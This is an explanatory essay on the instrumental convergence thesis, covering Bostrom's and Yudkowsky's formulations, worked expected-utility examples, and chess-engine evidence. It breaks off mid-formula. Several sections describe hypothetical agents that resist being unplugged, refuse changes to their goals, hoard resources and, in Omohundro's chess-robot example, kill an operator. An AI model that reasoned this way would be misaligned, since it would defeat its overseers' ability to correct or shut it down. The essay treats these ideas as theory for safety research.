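# Instrumental convergence: why different final goals can recommend the same means

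## What does the instrumental convergence thesis claim?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will often adopt the same intermediate goals. For example, a machine built to make paperclips and a machine built to make diamonds both need energy, raw material and time, and both stop producing if someone switches them off. Philosophers and AI researchers use the thesis mainly to reason about advanced artificial agents, because it could help them predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

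### The basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. Someone who packs an umbrella because rain is forecast, for example, is an agent. When writers on this subject say that an agent "wants" something, they mean that its choices tend towards that outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

A final goal, which some writers call a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a woman might have the final goal of being at her sister's wedding in another city. She also wants a train ticket, but only because it would help her get there, so getting the ticket is an instrumental goal. If her sister moved the wedding to the house next door, she would still want to attend but would no longer want the ticket.

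A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. Suppose the woman's function gives 10 to arriving on time, 4 to arriving late and 0 to missing the day. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the train has a 90% chance of getting her there on time and a 10% chance of getting her there late, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. A car with a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of arriving late has an expected utility of 8.2, so she takes the train. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent may meet. Hers might be to take the train, rent a car if the train does not run, and telephone if the roads are closed too.

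Most arguments about instrumental convergence assume an idealised agent that perfectly maximises expected utility, although nobody plans an ordinary trip this way. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the usual justification in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008. A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann shows that an agent which does not act as if it maximised expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and gaining nothing by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds arguments of this kind less convincing. An agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by keeping a few of them, and it saves the effort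 of correcting them.

### From Minsky's machine to Bostrom's thesis

The best-known early illustration is attributed to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT. A machine is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and consumes the Earth to build supercomputers that can search for a proof faster. The task doesn't mention computers or the Earth, but the machine uses both as means to the proof. The story survives second-hand. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes it from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, and Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky.

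Parts of the idea appeared well before it had a name. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who warned in 1970 that cutting the power might not stop a very intelligent machine, since it could first arrange to replace its operators with robots. The timeline also lists Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), about a self-spreading program that comes to protect itself and gather resources.

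Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would share a set of drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He claimed that such systems would model and improve themselves, clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions. They would protect those functions from modification, their internal measurement of utility from corruption, and themselves from harm. They would also acquire resources and use them efficiently. As a deliberately harmless-sounding example, he used a robot whose only aim is to play chess, and argued that if carelessly designed it would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

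Bostrom kept the underlying idea but dropped the word "drive" because he thought it suggested something like a human urge, which willpower may or may not resist. His counterexample is filing a tax return. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file, but filing is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies because failing to do so causes trouble that interferes with almost anything else they want.

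Bostrom claims that certain instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chances of the agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals ...". From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His definition therefore combines a claim about what is useful with a claim about what agents will do. Critics such as Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, have challenged the use of the thesis to predict that AI systems will seek power. The definition is also weaker than Bostrom's wording just before it, where he speaks of means useful to "almost any final goal", because "a wide range" of goals could in principle be a minority.

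He lists five convergent goals, each with conditions attached:

- Self-preservation. An agent whose final goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being around. A program that can copy itself, however, need not care about any particular copy or body.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals. Bostrom considers this in a sense more fundamental than survival. Even so, an agent might change its goals on purpose, for example to make a promise credible to others who can inspect them.
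- Cognitive enhancement, that is, better reasoning and more information. Only the useful kinds count, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom's illustration is the sea squirt larva, which fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its brain.
- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. Against the benefit stand the costs of obtaining a technology and learning to use it. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons by their own lights.
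- Resource acquisition. What resources are worth depends on the technology available to exploit them, and a latecomer may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach.

Bostrom applies the strongest version of the last item, unlimited acquisition, only to a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rival. He concedes that competition among several superintelligences complicates the analysis in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend".

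### Yudkowsky's formulation

How wide is a wide range? Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment, tried to pin this down in Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work. Start with the set of all policies open to an agent, written $\Pi$. Divide it into a class $X$ and the remainder, $\neg X$. Each goal $k$ has a utility function $U_k$, and for each there is a best policy:

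$$\pi_k = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi]$$

$\pi_k$ is the policy with the highest expected utility under the utility function $U_k$. The class $X$ is a convergent strategy if $\pi_k$ is in $X$ for most goals that have a compact description.

Yudkowsky's example for $X$ is "transport matter and energy efficiently". He imagines four superintelligent agents: one maximises paperclips, one maximises diamonds, one wants a single button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and one wants a flourishing civilisation spread across galaxies. Their best policies would differ in many details, but he expects all four policies to be in $X$.

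$U_k$ does not need to refer to $X$ for this to happen. Every passenger on an aeroplane has bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they are fond of buying tickets. Likewise, an agent that gathers energy to make paperclips needs no separate desire for energy. Such a desire might even get in the way, by leading the agent to hoard energy it should be using to make paperclips.

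The definition is also demanding because it compares $X$ with every alternative. If you need to be in San Francisco, a $20,000 plane ticket is better than staying at home but worse than a $400 ticket from another seller. Similarly, it is not enough to show that a strategy serves most goals better than doing nothing; there must be no better policy outside $X$. A critic can therefore challenge a claimed convergence by producing a policy outside $X$ that seems to serve most goals better than any known policy within it. The Arbital page uses this argument against the claim that "trade with humans and respect their property" is convergent. Trade might bring a paperclip maximiser more paperclips than doing nothing, but if seizing everything would bring it still more, respect for property is not convergent.

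The thesis therefore depends heavily on how broadly $X$ is defined. "Acquire resources" is so broad that it is hard to imagine a better policy outside it, whereas "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is almost certainly worse than some alternative. But $X$ can also be too broad. If it includes all policies, every goal's best policy falls inside it and the claim of convergence is empty.

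The word "most" needs a definition, because there are infinitely many possible goals and no obvious way to count them. Yudkowsky offers a semi-formal one. He starts with a simple programming language, such as the language of Turing machines (a minimal mathematical model of a computer) or Python 2 without most of its libraries. He takes every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long and treats it as a utility function, which receives a description of an outcome and returns a number. One program might count the paperclips in the description; another might return 1 if the button is down and 0 if it is up. He excludes programs that take too long to run, and those so irregular that no realistic amount of computing could find policies that score well. He then considers the best findable policy for each remaining program. If at least 90% of these policies appear to lie in $X$, he calls $X$ instrumentally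 convergent.

Yudkowsky describes the 90% threshold as arbitrary, and nobody carries out the count. The recipe defines what a claim of convergence means, but we have to judge whether the claim is true by whether, given our beliefs about the universe, it "sure looks like" the threshold is met.

The choice of programs also matters. The number of possible bit strings doubles with each added bit, so before any filtering about half of them have the full length of 1,000 bits, and the simplest goals get no extra weight. A thousand bits is also only 125 characters of ordinary text. A program that counts paperclips might fit, but one that describes a flourishing civilisation probably would not, unless the language for describing outcomes already contained most of the idea. These choices matter little for a strategy that nearly every goal recommends, but a different way of counting could change whether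 a strategy near the threshold counts as convergent.

### What the thesis leaves open

Even a true claim of convergence allows exceptions. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips without using superconductors will not use superconductors, however useful they are for nearly everything else. If a particular oak tree is precious to you, you will not fell it for timber, even though felling it would serve most of the goals you might have had. Convergence is therefore a guide for cases in which the goal is unknown, and once the goal is known, one has to reason from it instead.

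The thesis also has no ethical implications. The fact that a strategy would serve both the paperclip maximiser and the diamond maximiser is not evidence that it would be good or bad for people. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are convergent goals too, and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical. But an agent that cooperates only as a means to its goal will stop when another means works better. Bostrom describes an agent whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It may behave well for years, but it will stop cooperating once it expects to get more decimals by destroying humanity.

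The thesis describes the space of possible agents. Developers do not pick programs from that space at random, so the thesis does not predict what any laboratory will build. They might build a system with a small, bounded task and a penalty for side effects, which would have little use for extra resources. According to the Arbital page, convergence implies that somebody would have to design such an exception deliberately. The page gives no probability that developers will want to do so or that they will succeed.

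### Why the orthogonality thesis comes first

Someone could accept everything so far and still think it has no bearing on real machines. Perhaps any machine intelligent enough to matter would also be wise enough to have decent goals. The goals of capable machines would then all belong to a small and unusual subset of possible goals, and we could infer nothing about them from a fact about most possible goals.

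Before he turns to convergence, Bostrom sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which can be used to count sand grains as well as to cure disease. This narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend. A philosopher who believes that a fully rational being would grasp moral truths and act on them can still accept orthogonality, because Bostrom does not claim that a superintelligent machine would be fully rational in that sense. He allows some minor exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be less intelligent may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing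 that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible as well as conceivable in theory.

According to the Arbital page, an agent can last and become powerful without valuing survival for its own sake. An agent that wants only paperclips, for example, already has reasons to stay in operation and to gather what it needs. The range of goals among successful agents therefore need not be small.

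Orthogonality, however, is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not mean giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Together, the two theses imply that highly capable agents with reasons to gather resources and resist interference could exist, and that most of the goals such agents might have would give them those reasons. How likely a given method of building AI is to produce such an agent is an empirical question that depends on which goals the method tends to instil.

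## Why would unrelated goals recommend the same means?

Paperclips are usually steel and diamonds are carbon, but before a factory can make either, somebody has to find the raw material, dig it up, move it and supply power to the machines that shape it. Any plan for changing the physical world uses matter, energy and time, and needs an agent that knows how to carry it out and keeps working until it is finished. These requirements depend much more on how the world works than on what the agent wants, so agents with unrelated goals may do mostly the same work.

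The overlap is greatest in the early steps. A wire-bending machine is useless to the diamond maker, but a power station is useful to both, because the same electricity can bend wire or run a diamond press. Better technology widens the overlap. Iron ore may be useless to someone who cannot smelt it, but Bostrom expects that an agent with mature technology could use space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work) for almost any purpose.

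### The alien cable

Yudkowsky's example in Arbital is a structure of giant metal pipes on a distant planet, crossed in places by cables. The cables are superconductors, which carry current without resistance, and they are running at high voltage. You would conclude that someone built the structure even if you had no idea what it was for. Many kinds of manufacturers extract material in one place and use it in another, and hard pipes hold their shape while carrying it. Almost anything a manufacturer does takes energy, and a superconductor looks like an efficient way to deliver it.

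The inference is Bayesian, meaning that it compares how probable the evidence would be under rival explanations. If $k$ stands for a goal that the builders might have had, the probability of finding such a cable, given that there were builders, is an average over their possible goals:

$$P(\text{cable} \mid \text{builders}) = \sum_k P(k)\, P(\text{cable} \mid k)$$

Suppose this average is 0.2, because many different goals would lead builders to lay such a cable. Suppose also that geology would produce one on a planet like this with a probability of one in a million. The cable is then 200,000 times as probable with builders as without them. Even if you had put the odds against builders at 1,000 to 1 before seeing the cable, they are now 200 to 1 in favour.

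You learn very little about what the builders wanted from finding the cable, though. If car makers and computer makers were equally likely to lay it, finding it doesn't change the odds of one goal relative to the other. A wire-bending machine would be far more informative, because few goals call for one.

Nobody knows whether superconductors would still be the best way to move energy at the limit of technology. The argument only requires that the best method, whatever it is, depends little on whether the energy is used to make diamonds or paperclips. That seems plausible for moving energy, but less plausible for more specialised equipment.

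### One more joule

Yudkowsky considers whether each of his four superintelligent agents would seek resources. The paperclip maximiser and the diamond maximiser need matter and energy for their products. The agent that wants a flourishing civilisation can use slightly more of both to make the civilisation slightly larger, or its people's lives slightly longer and happier. The agent that wants its button kept pressed is the hard case, because a brick would seem to be enough.

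He gives a condition that is sufficient for an agent to use all the energy it can get. For every plan $\pi_i$, there is another plan $\pi_j$ that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_j] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_i]$$

Suppose that for any plan, another plan that uses more energy would achieve the goal better. This can hold only while more energy is available. Within that limit, a plan that leaves any usable energy behind cannot be the best one, because a plan that also used that energy would be better.

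The button meets the condition because a brick can fail. An earthquake might shift it, the spring might corrode, or a meteorite might hit the building. The agent can build a fortress around the button and store energy to maintain the fortress and repair the button. If this brings the probability of success to 0.999, a second fortress or a longer-lasting store of energy might bring it to 0.9999, and the probability can keep rising without ever reaching 1. Yudkowsky imagines the agent using the mass-energy of an entire star for an improvement the size of the one from 0.999 to 0.9999.

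Most people would accept 0.999 because they have other uses for a star. The agent's utility function gives weight only to the button, so the agent prefers even a tiny improvement to leaving the star alone. This would no longer hold if gathering the energy put the button at risk, for instance by provoking an otherwise indifferent rival, or if the agent had a bounded task and a penalty for side effects.

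Acquiring resources also takes effort and resources, and $\pi_j$ must still yield a net gain after these are subtracted. Bostrom argues that an agent that could build self-reproducing space probes would need to put in far less, because one successful launch could begin the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. He applies this even to an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use distant matter to build further defences around the planet and computers that work out better ways to run it. The benefit of each addition would fall steeply, but each would also take less effort and fewer resources to obtain.

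Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially, so that a paperclip next century counts for much less than one today. Because light speed limits how fast the agent can expand, its holdings can grow only polynomially, which is eventually far slower than the discount shrinks their value. Bostrom argues that expansion can still remain worthwhile, because the discount also applies to the resources spent on it. Seen from today, the resources gained by a probe launched in 100 million years and the resources spent on it are both worth almost nothing. This is a good reason to think that an agent which finds expansion worthwhile once will go on finding it worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the first probe is worth launching. The agent spends resources on a probe before it gains any, and with a steep enough discount that delay alone could make every launch a loss.

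### What survival, stable goals, knowledge and self-improvement add

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) returns to the chess-playing robot from his earlier paper, whose utility function now rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If a roboticist unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so its expected number of wins is higher if it prevents the unplugging, even though its utility function contains nothing about being switched on. It has the same reason to store its data in several places, check the copies for errors and guard against intruders.

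Omohundro then argues that if the roboticist seems likely to keep trying, the robot has a reason to stop him permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Unlike the first step, this one also assumes that the robot expects to lose fewer games by killing him than by responding in any other way. A robot that expects the police to arrive might conclude otherwise.

Survival is useful to an agent only insofar as the agent can still advance its goal. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, points out that you cannot fetch coffee if you are dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) notes that a coffee-fetching machine therefore has a reason to survive only until it has brought the coffee. An agent might also leave the work to a copy of itself, but Omohundro thinks it would usually still want to survive, because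 it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

Goal preservation works in a similar way. Suppose someone offers to alter the chess robot so that it also values playing checkers. The altered robot would be content to divide its time between the two games. But the robot has to decide whether to allow the change using its present utility function, which values chess and not checkers. It refuses because a future with checkers in it contains less chess. Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must reason like this. Even on Omohundro's account, a system might accept a change to its goals in some circumstances. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and one facing defeat in war might accept a change that keeps some of its original goals, because the alternative is destruction.

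The value of information can be put in numbers. Suppose a paperclip maker can afford one mine and has two valleys to choose from. One holds enough iron for a million paperclips and the other holds none, and the maker doesn't know which is which. If it digs at random, it can expect 500,000 paperclips. If a survey tells it where the iron is, it can expect a million. The survey is therefore worth up to 500,000 paperclips to an agent that has no curiosity at all. A diamond maker looking for carbon would do the same sum. In general, if $a$ is an action and $s$ is the true state of the world, the value of learning $s$ before acting is

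$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\max_a U(a,s)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_s\big[U(a,s)\big]$$

The first term is the average result when the agent can choose the best action for each state, and the second is the best average it can get without knowing the state. The difference is never negative, since an informed agent can always ignore the information and dig where it would have dug anyway. It is zero if the information would not change any decision. Bostrom warns that this model leaves out a lot. It assumes that the agent doesn't value knowledge or ignorance for its own sake, and that others cannot see into its mind. When they can, knowing less may be safer. For example, a robber has little use for a bank clerk who doesn't know the combination of the safe.

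Self-improvement can reduce an agent's output now and increase it later. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and shutting it for 30 days to redesign it would double its output. By day 60 the redesigned factory has caught up, with 60,000 paperclips either way. By day 1,000 it has made 1,940,000, against 1,000,000 without the redesign. The same arithmetic applies to a better chess program or a better way of making diamonds. An agent loses the time once and benefits for as long as it keeps working, so it does best to make the improvement early. If its task ends on day 40, it should skip the redesign, because it would not have time to catch up.

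An agent must also divide its resources among these means, because a joule used for research cannot also be used for defence. Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, an agent should keep moving resources to whichever part of itself would do most for the goal with a little more, until an extra unit would do equally well everywhere. The balance will differ between agents, so the one with the button may put most of its energy into walls and the paperclip maker may put most of its energy into mines.

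### Why no separate drive is needed

An agent can seek energy, survival or knowledge without liking them for their own sake, just as passengers buy plane tickets only because they want to get somewhere. Passengers who have just landed in Oslo usually have no use for a ticket to Lisbon.

An agent's utility function can be about being in Oslo and nothing else, and the agent may still buy a ticket. It looks for the plan with the best expected result, and the plan it finds includes a ticket. Yudkowsky traces the mistake of thinking that such an agent must value tickets themselves to the assumption that a successful agent's utility function must be a sum, with one term for tickets and another for everything else.

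Whether an agent values something for its own sake or only as a means becomes clear when that thing stops helping it achieve anything else. For example, an AI that valued raw material for its own sake might tear down a working paperclip factory for the steel, while a paperclip maximiser would leave the factory standing at least until it was no longer useful.

An agent with no separate drive to pursue a means has to see how that means serves its goal. According to Arbital, a program will not work out that it should acquire more computing power unless it understands that it is a program and that it can achieve more with more computing power. Trial and error, however, could lead to the same behaviour without that understanding. If an agent's results improve whenever it gets more computing power, training may reinforce the actions that led to the increase.

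However, trial and error can also produce a separate drive. Humans are curious even about things that will never help them survive or have children, because they evolved a taste for information itself and don't have to calculate its value each time. Ngo and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen in machine learning. Many real tasks require resources, so training on many tasks could consistently reward acquiring them and make resources one of an AI system's goals. They describe a small-scale precedent in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening boxes with keys, using one key per box. During training, there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters gave the agent more keys than boxes, it kept collecting keys, even though it could no longer use most of them.

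This kind of behaviour is not instrumental convergence, because the spare keys did not help with the goal of opening boxes. A drive for resources is therefore unnecessary, but a trained system might still have one, and it could then gather resources when its other goals gave it no reason to.

### Beating every alternative

The calculations above mostly compare having something with not having it, such as a survey with no survey, or a redesigned factory with the old one. These comparisons are enough to show that a means is useful, but the $20,000 ticket to San Francisco is also useful, and it is still a bad choice if there is a $400 ticket. Convergence also requires that no policy outside the class be better.

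It is hard to check a claim about every alternative, because a superintelligent agent may think of plans that we cannot. Yudkowsky addresses this by starting from a plan we can describe, in which a paperclip maximiser that initially faces no opposition spreads as far as possible and turns all the matter it reaches into paperclips. He supposes that it could make $10^{55}$ of them, using most of the mass-energy of most of the stars it could get to before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. At a gram each, they would weigh about as much as five billion trillion Suns.

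This number is a lower bound. If the agent is at least as good at making paperclips as we are at thinking up ways to make them, it will end up with at least $10^{55}$, even if it uses a method we have never thought of. Anyone who predicts that it will leave most of that matter alone therefore needs a reason to expect that doing so would yield more than $10^{55}$ paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks it very unlikely that an agent could make $10^{60}$ without acquiring more resources.

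The same reasoning counts against proposed convergent strategies that are too narrow, such as trading with humans and respecting their property. If a critic finds a plan that serves the agent's goal better, the agent has reason to reject the proposed strategy. The critic doesn't have to claim that the agent would adopt the new plan, because a third plan may be better than both.

This argument is persuasive for a class as broad as "acquire more resources", but it relies on a judgement about which plans look possible and assumes that nobody can resist the agent. An agent surrounded by stronger rivals could not count on $10^{55}$ paperclips, and the minimum it could guarantee itself might be low enough for trade to match or beat. Later theorems replace the judgement with proof, but only for precisely defined mathematical models.

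### Money, primary goods and power

People have long recognised that some things are worth having whatever your goals are. Money is the obvious example, and many people save it before they know what they will spend it on. Omohundro's chess robot would want money too, to pay for chess books and tutors. But money is useful only where others accept it, so an agent with no one left to trade with would have no use for it.

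Human behavior is also imperfect evidence for instrumental convergence. Bostrom observes that people accumulate a great deal of wealth to gain status, friends and mates. A machine need not care about any of these, so human wealth-seeking is the wrong reason to expect it to hoard resources. Bostrom bases his case for unlimited acquisition on what an agent could do with the resources.

The political philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea in his theory of justice. In the 1971 first edition of his book, he described "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, as things that rational people want whatever else they want. That is close to a claim of instrumental convergence about human beings. In the preface to the revised edition, however, Rawls (1999, *A Theory of Justice*) calls this account one of the original's serious weaknesses. It left unclear whether primary goods depend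 on human psychology alone or also on a moral ideal of the person. He decided that they also depend on the moral ideal, and redefined them as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate throughout their lives. He did not withdraw the observation that people with different aims want many of the same things, but his later theory doesn't rest on it and offers little support for a claim about agents in general.

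The closest precedent is Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 10, Hobbes defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good, and he counts riches, reputation and friends among the instruments for acquiring more power. In chapter 11, he starts from the premise that people share no single highest good. Their passions differ, as do their opinions about what causes what. He nevertheless attributes to all of them a restless desire for "power after power" that ends only when they die.

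Hobbes argues that even a man who would be content with moderate power cannot be sure of keeping what he has unless he acquires more. Kings, who have the most power, therefore work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. The agent with the button builds its second fortress for much the same reason, although the only threats it faces may be earthquakes and corrosion. Hobbes also recognizes something like the value of information. He says that anxiety about the future leads people to inquire into causes, because understanding causes helps them arrange the present to their advantage.

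In the same chapter, though, Hobbes observes that the love of ease and the fear of death lead people to obey a common power. So does the desire for knowledge, because people who want to study need leisure, and to have leisure they need someone else to protect them. People with different aims may all want security, and for many of them the best way to get it is to submit to someone stronger.

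## What does the comparison with chess engines show?

Hobbes drew his evidence from human beings, who are alike in many ways that have nothing to do with good planning. Chess engines, the programs that choose chess moves, are a cleaner test because we know exactly what their goals are and can compare their choices position by position.

In a parenthetical remark on Arbital, Yudkowsky uses chess engines to illustrate the claim that convergence becomes stronger as agents get better at finding means to their ends. Two very strong engines given a chess problem that a human could solve will probably solve it the same way. Two weak engines are less likely to do so, because each has quirks that may lead it to an odd solution of its own.

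A small model shows why this is plausible. Suppose only one move solves the problem. Each engine finds it with probability $p$, independently of the other, and otherwise plays one of $k$ wrong moves at random. The probability that both engines play the same move is

$$p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{k}$$

Here $p^2$ is the chance that both engines find the answer, and the remaining term is the chance that they make the same mistake. With four tempting wrong moves, engines that find the answer half the time agree in 31% of cases, and engines that find it 90% of the time agree in 81%.

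The model assumes that weak engines make different mistakes, and weakness reduces agreement only when they do. If there is only one tempting wrong move, such as capturing a pawn left as bait, two engines that each make it nine times in ten will agree in 82% of cases.

Both engines in Yudkowsky's comparison have the same goal, checkmate, and differ only in skill. Instrumental convergence is about agents with different goals, so the comparison can show at most that greater skill removes quirks, which is only part of how skill affects convergence. The comparison also applies only to problems with a single best solution.

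### When several moves are equally good

With perfect play, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and all moves that keep a win are equally good, so two perfect players could choose different moves. *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?* (Ferdy and Laskos, 2019), a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, includes a calculation of how often they would agree. If 60% of positions have one best move and 40% have two, and perfect players choose at random between equals, they will agree on 60% + 40%/2 = 80% of positions. Another participant, Uri Blass, thought that most positions have more than two equally good moves. In that case a perfect player choosing at random might match a strong engine less than half the time.

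AlphaZero provides a real example. The AI laboratory DeepMind trained this program by having it play against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared how four training runs with different random seeds responded to the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's third move brings out a bishop to attack a black knight. Two of the trained networks strongly preferred the Berlin Defence, in which Black brings out the other knight, and gave it 93% and 89% of their weight. The other two gave 89% and 86% to a small pawn move that challenges the bishop.

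These figures show the networks' move preferences before the program searches ahead. Even so, four networks with the same design and goal split evenly between two moves. McGrath and colleagues were not very surprised, because in chess theory there is no major difference between the replies. They found much more agreement about general features of the game. When they repeated their analysis on a second training run, the network's internal representations of human chess concepts developed in a remarkably similar way.

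Weak players sometimes agree more than strong ones, as the history of first moves shows. White has 20 possible first moves, and an untrained AlphaZero network weights them about equally. After a million training steps, three of the runs had narrowed their choice to the equivalent of seven or eight equally weighted moves. (Random noise during training inflates this number somewhat.) Human players' choices widened over time. In the 135 recorded games from 1400 to 1800 that McGrath and colleagues used, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn, and the choices were equivalent to about 1.3 equally weighted moves. By the end of the twentieth century, top players' choices were equivalent to nearly four. The early players were weaker but agreed more, probably because they shared a habit. Later players learned that other moves were also good.

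### How often do engines choose the same move?

Between 2010 and 2012, Don Dailey, one of the programmers of the engine Komodo, developed a tool that measures how similar two engines are. It gives both engines the same 8,238 positions and counts how often they choose the same move. Chess programmers have used it mainly to look for engines that borrow code from others.

In a 2019 report on rebel13.nl, Ed Schröder and Chris Whittington applied the tool to 135 engines, each looking only one move ahead. Engines with no known connection usually chose the same move in 30% to 40% of positions. Schröder and Whittington took this to mean that a typical position in the set has about three sensible moves.

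The positions are a hard test of agreement, because most have no obvious best move. Ferdy, a member of the programmers' forum, used the engine Stockfish to compare the best and second-best moves in every position. In about 60% of them, the difference was less than a quarter of a pawn. Yudkowsky had in mind problems that a human could solve, and strong engines should agree on those much more often.

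Kai Laskos ran a test in August 2019 that comes close to Yudkowsky's comparison, though he had a different purpose. In *What the heck happens here?*, he gave the same engines different amounts of thinking time. They included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, and Stockfish, which then relied on deep search and hand-written rules for judging positions. The table gives the share of positions on which these two chose the same move.

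| | Leela, 0.2 seconds | Leela, 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, short time | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| Stockfish, 10 seconds | 54.1% | 59.3% |

The two engines agree least when both have little time and most when both have more. Copied code cannot explain the increase in agreement, because the programs stayed the same and only their thinking time changed. Stockfish's agreement with Fruit 2.1, an older engine whose thinking time did not change, fell from 37.5% to 34.8%. When Laskos gave Stockfish 30 seconds instead of 10, its agreement with Leela hardly changed.

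The amount of extra time Stockfish had is somewhat uncertain. Laskos gives its short time as one second, but his figures for the ordinary engines match those he posted in May for a tenth of a second, to the hundredth of a percentage point. He may have reused the old results, in which case Stockfish's long time was a hundred times its short time, rather than ten times.

It is also unclear why the two engines converge. Laskos suggested that most of these positions have a single correct move, which Leela usually finds quickly and Stockfish finds with more time. He was uneasy with this explanation because it requires more positions with a single correct move than he expected. Another forum member, Bojun Guo, argued that networks like Leela's learn to predict the result of a longer search from a single evaluation of the position. If so, searching longer could make Stockfish play more like Leela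 even where neither has found the best move.

Other comparisons between engines of different strength are harder to interpret, because stronger engines often share more of their design. *Maybe not the best diversity of strongest chess engines under development* (Laskos, November 2020) found that Leela agreed with Fruit 2.1 on 36% of positions, Stockfish 8 on 54%, Stockfish 11 on 57% and Stockfish 12 on 66%. The jump from 57% to 66% may owe more to the neural network that Stockfish 12 had adopted for judging positions than to its extra strength, since all the engines with neural networks in this test resembled one another.

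An engine's design can have a large effect on which moves it chooses. In the test from May 2019, three separate training runs of Leela chose the same move as each other on 71% to 75% of positions, but agreed with the other engines, some of which were also very strong, on only 36% to 50%.

Programmers also learn from successful rivals. The engine Shredder gained more than 300 rating points between versions 12 and 13, and its agreement with Stockfish 7 rose from 45% to 65%. Schröder and Whittington concluded that its programmer had borrowed from Stockfish's method of judging positions. If you plotted agreement against strength without allowing for such cases, you would mistake imitation for independent discovery.

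The thinking-time test is the best evidence here for Yudkowsky's claim, and it supports a modest effect. Giving both engines more time raised their agreement by about ten percentage points, but they still disagreed on four in ten positions. Hobbyists ran all these tests in 2019 and 2020, so they are weak evidence about today's strongest engines.

### Changing the goal

We can get closer to instrumental convergence by keeping the skill fixed and changing the goal. Suppose one player wants to give checkmate as quickly as possible, and another wants a safe win after a long endgame. Both benefit from an extra rook, which can join an attack on the king or help a pawn reach the far side of the board and become a queen. Both also benefit from mobility, which means having many squares their pieces can move to. The player in a hurry may give up a rook sooner, but until then both have similar reasons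 to keep it.

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine altered versions of chess. One version keeps the same legal moves but slightly changes what counts as winning. Stalemate, a position in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, is normally a draw. In this version, the player who forces it also wins.

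Another version lets pawns move sideways as well as forwards. Tomašev and colleagues estimated each piece's value in pawns from the results of 10,000 fast games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate wins | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

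Counting stalemate as a win did not change the ranking of the pieces by value, and most of the values changed little, although the rook lost about 15% of its value. Pawns that can move sideways are so useful that every other piece lost more than a third of its value relative to them.

The openings show the same contrast. Tomašev and colleagues measured how probable the opening sequences of ordinary chess are for a network trained under different rules. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

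$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\|q] = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\big[\log p(s) - \log q(s)\big]$$

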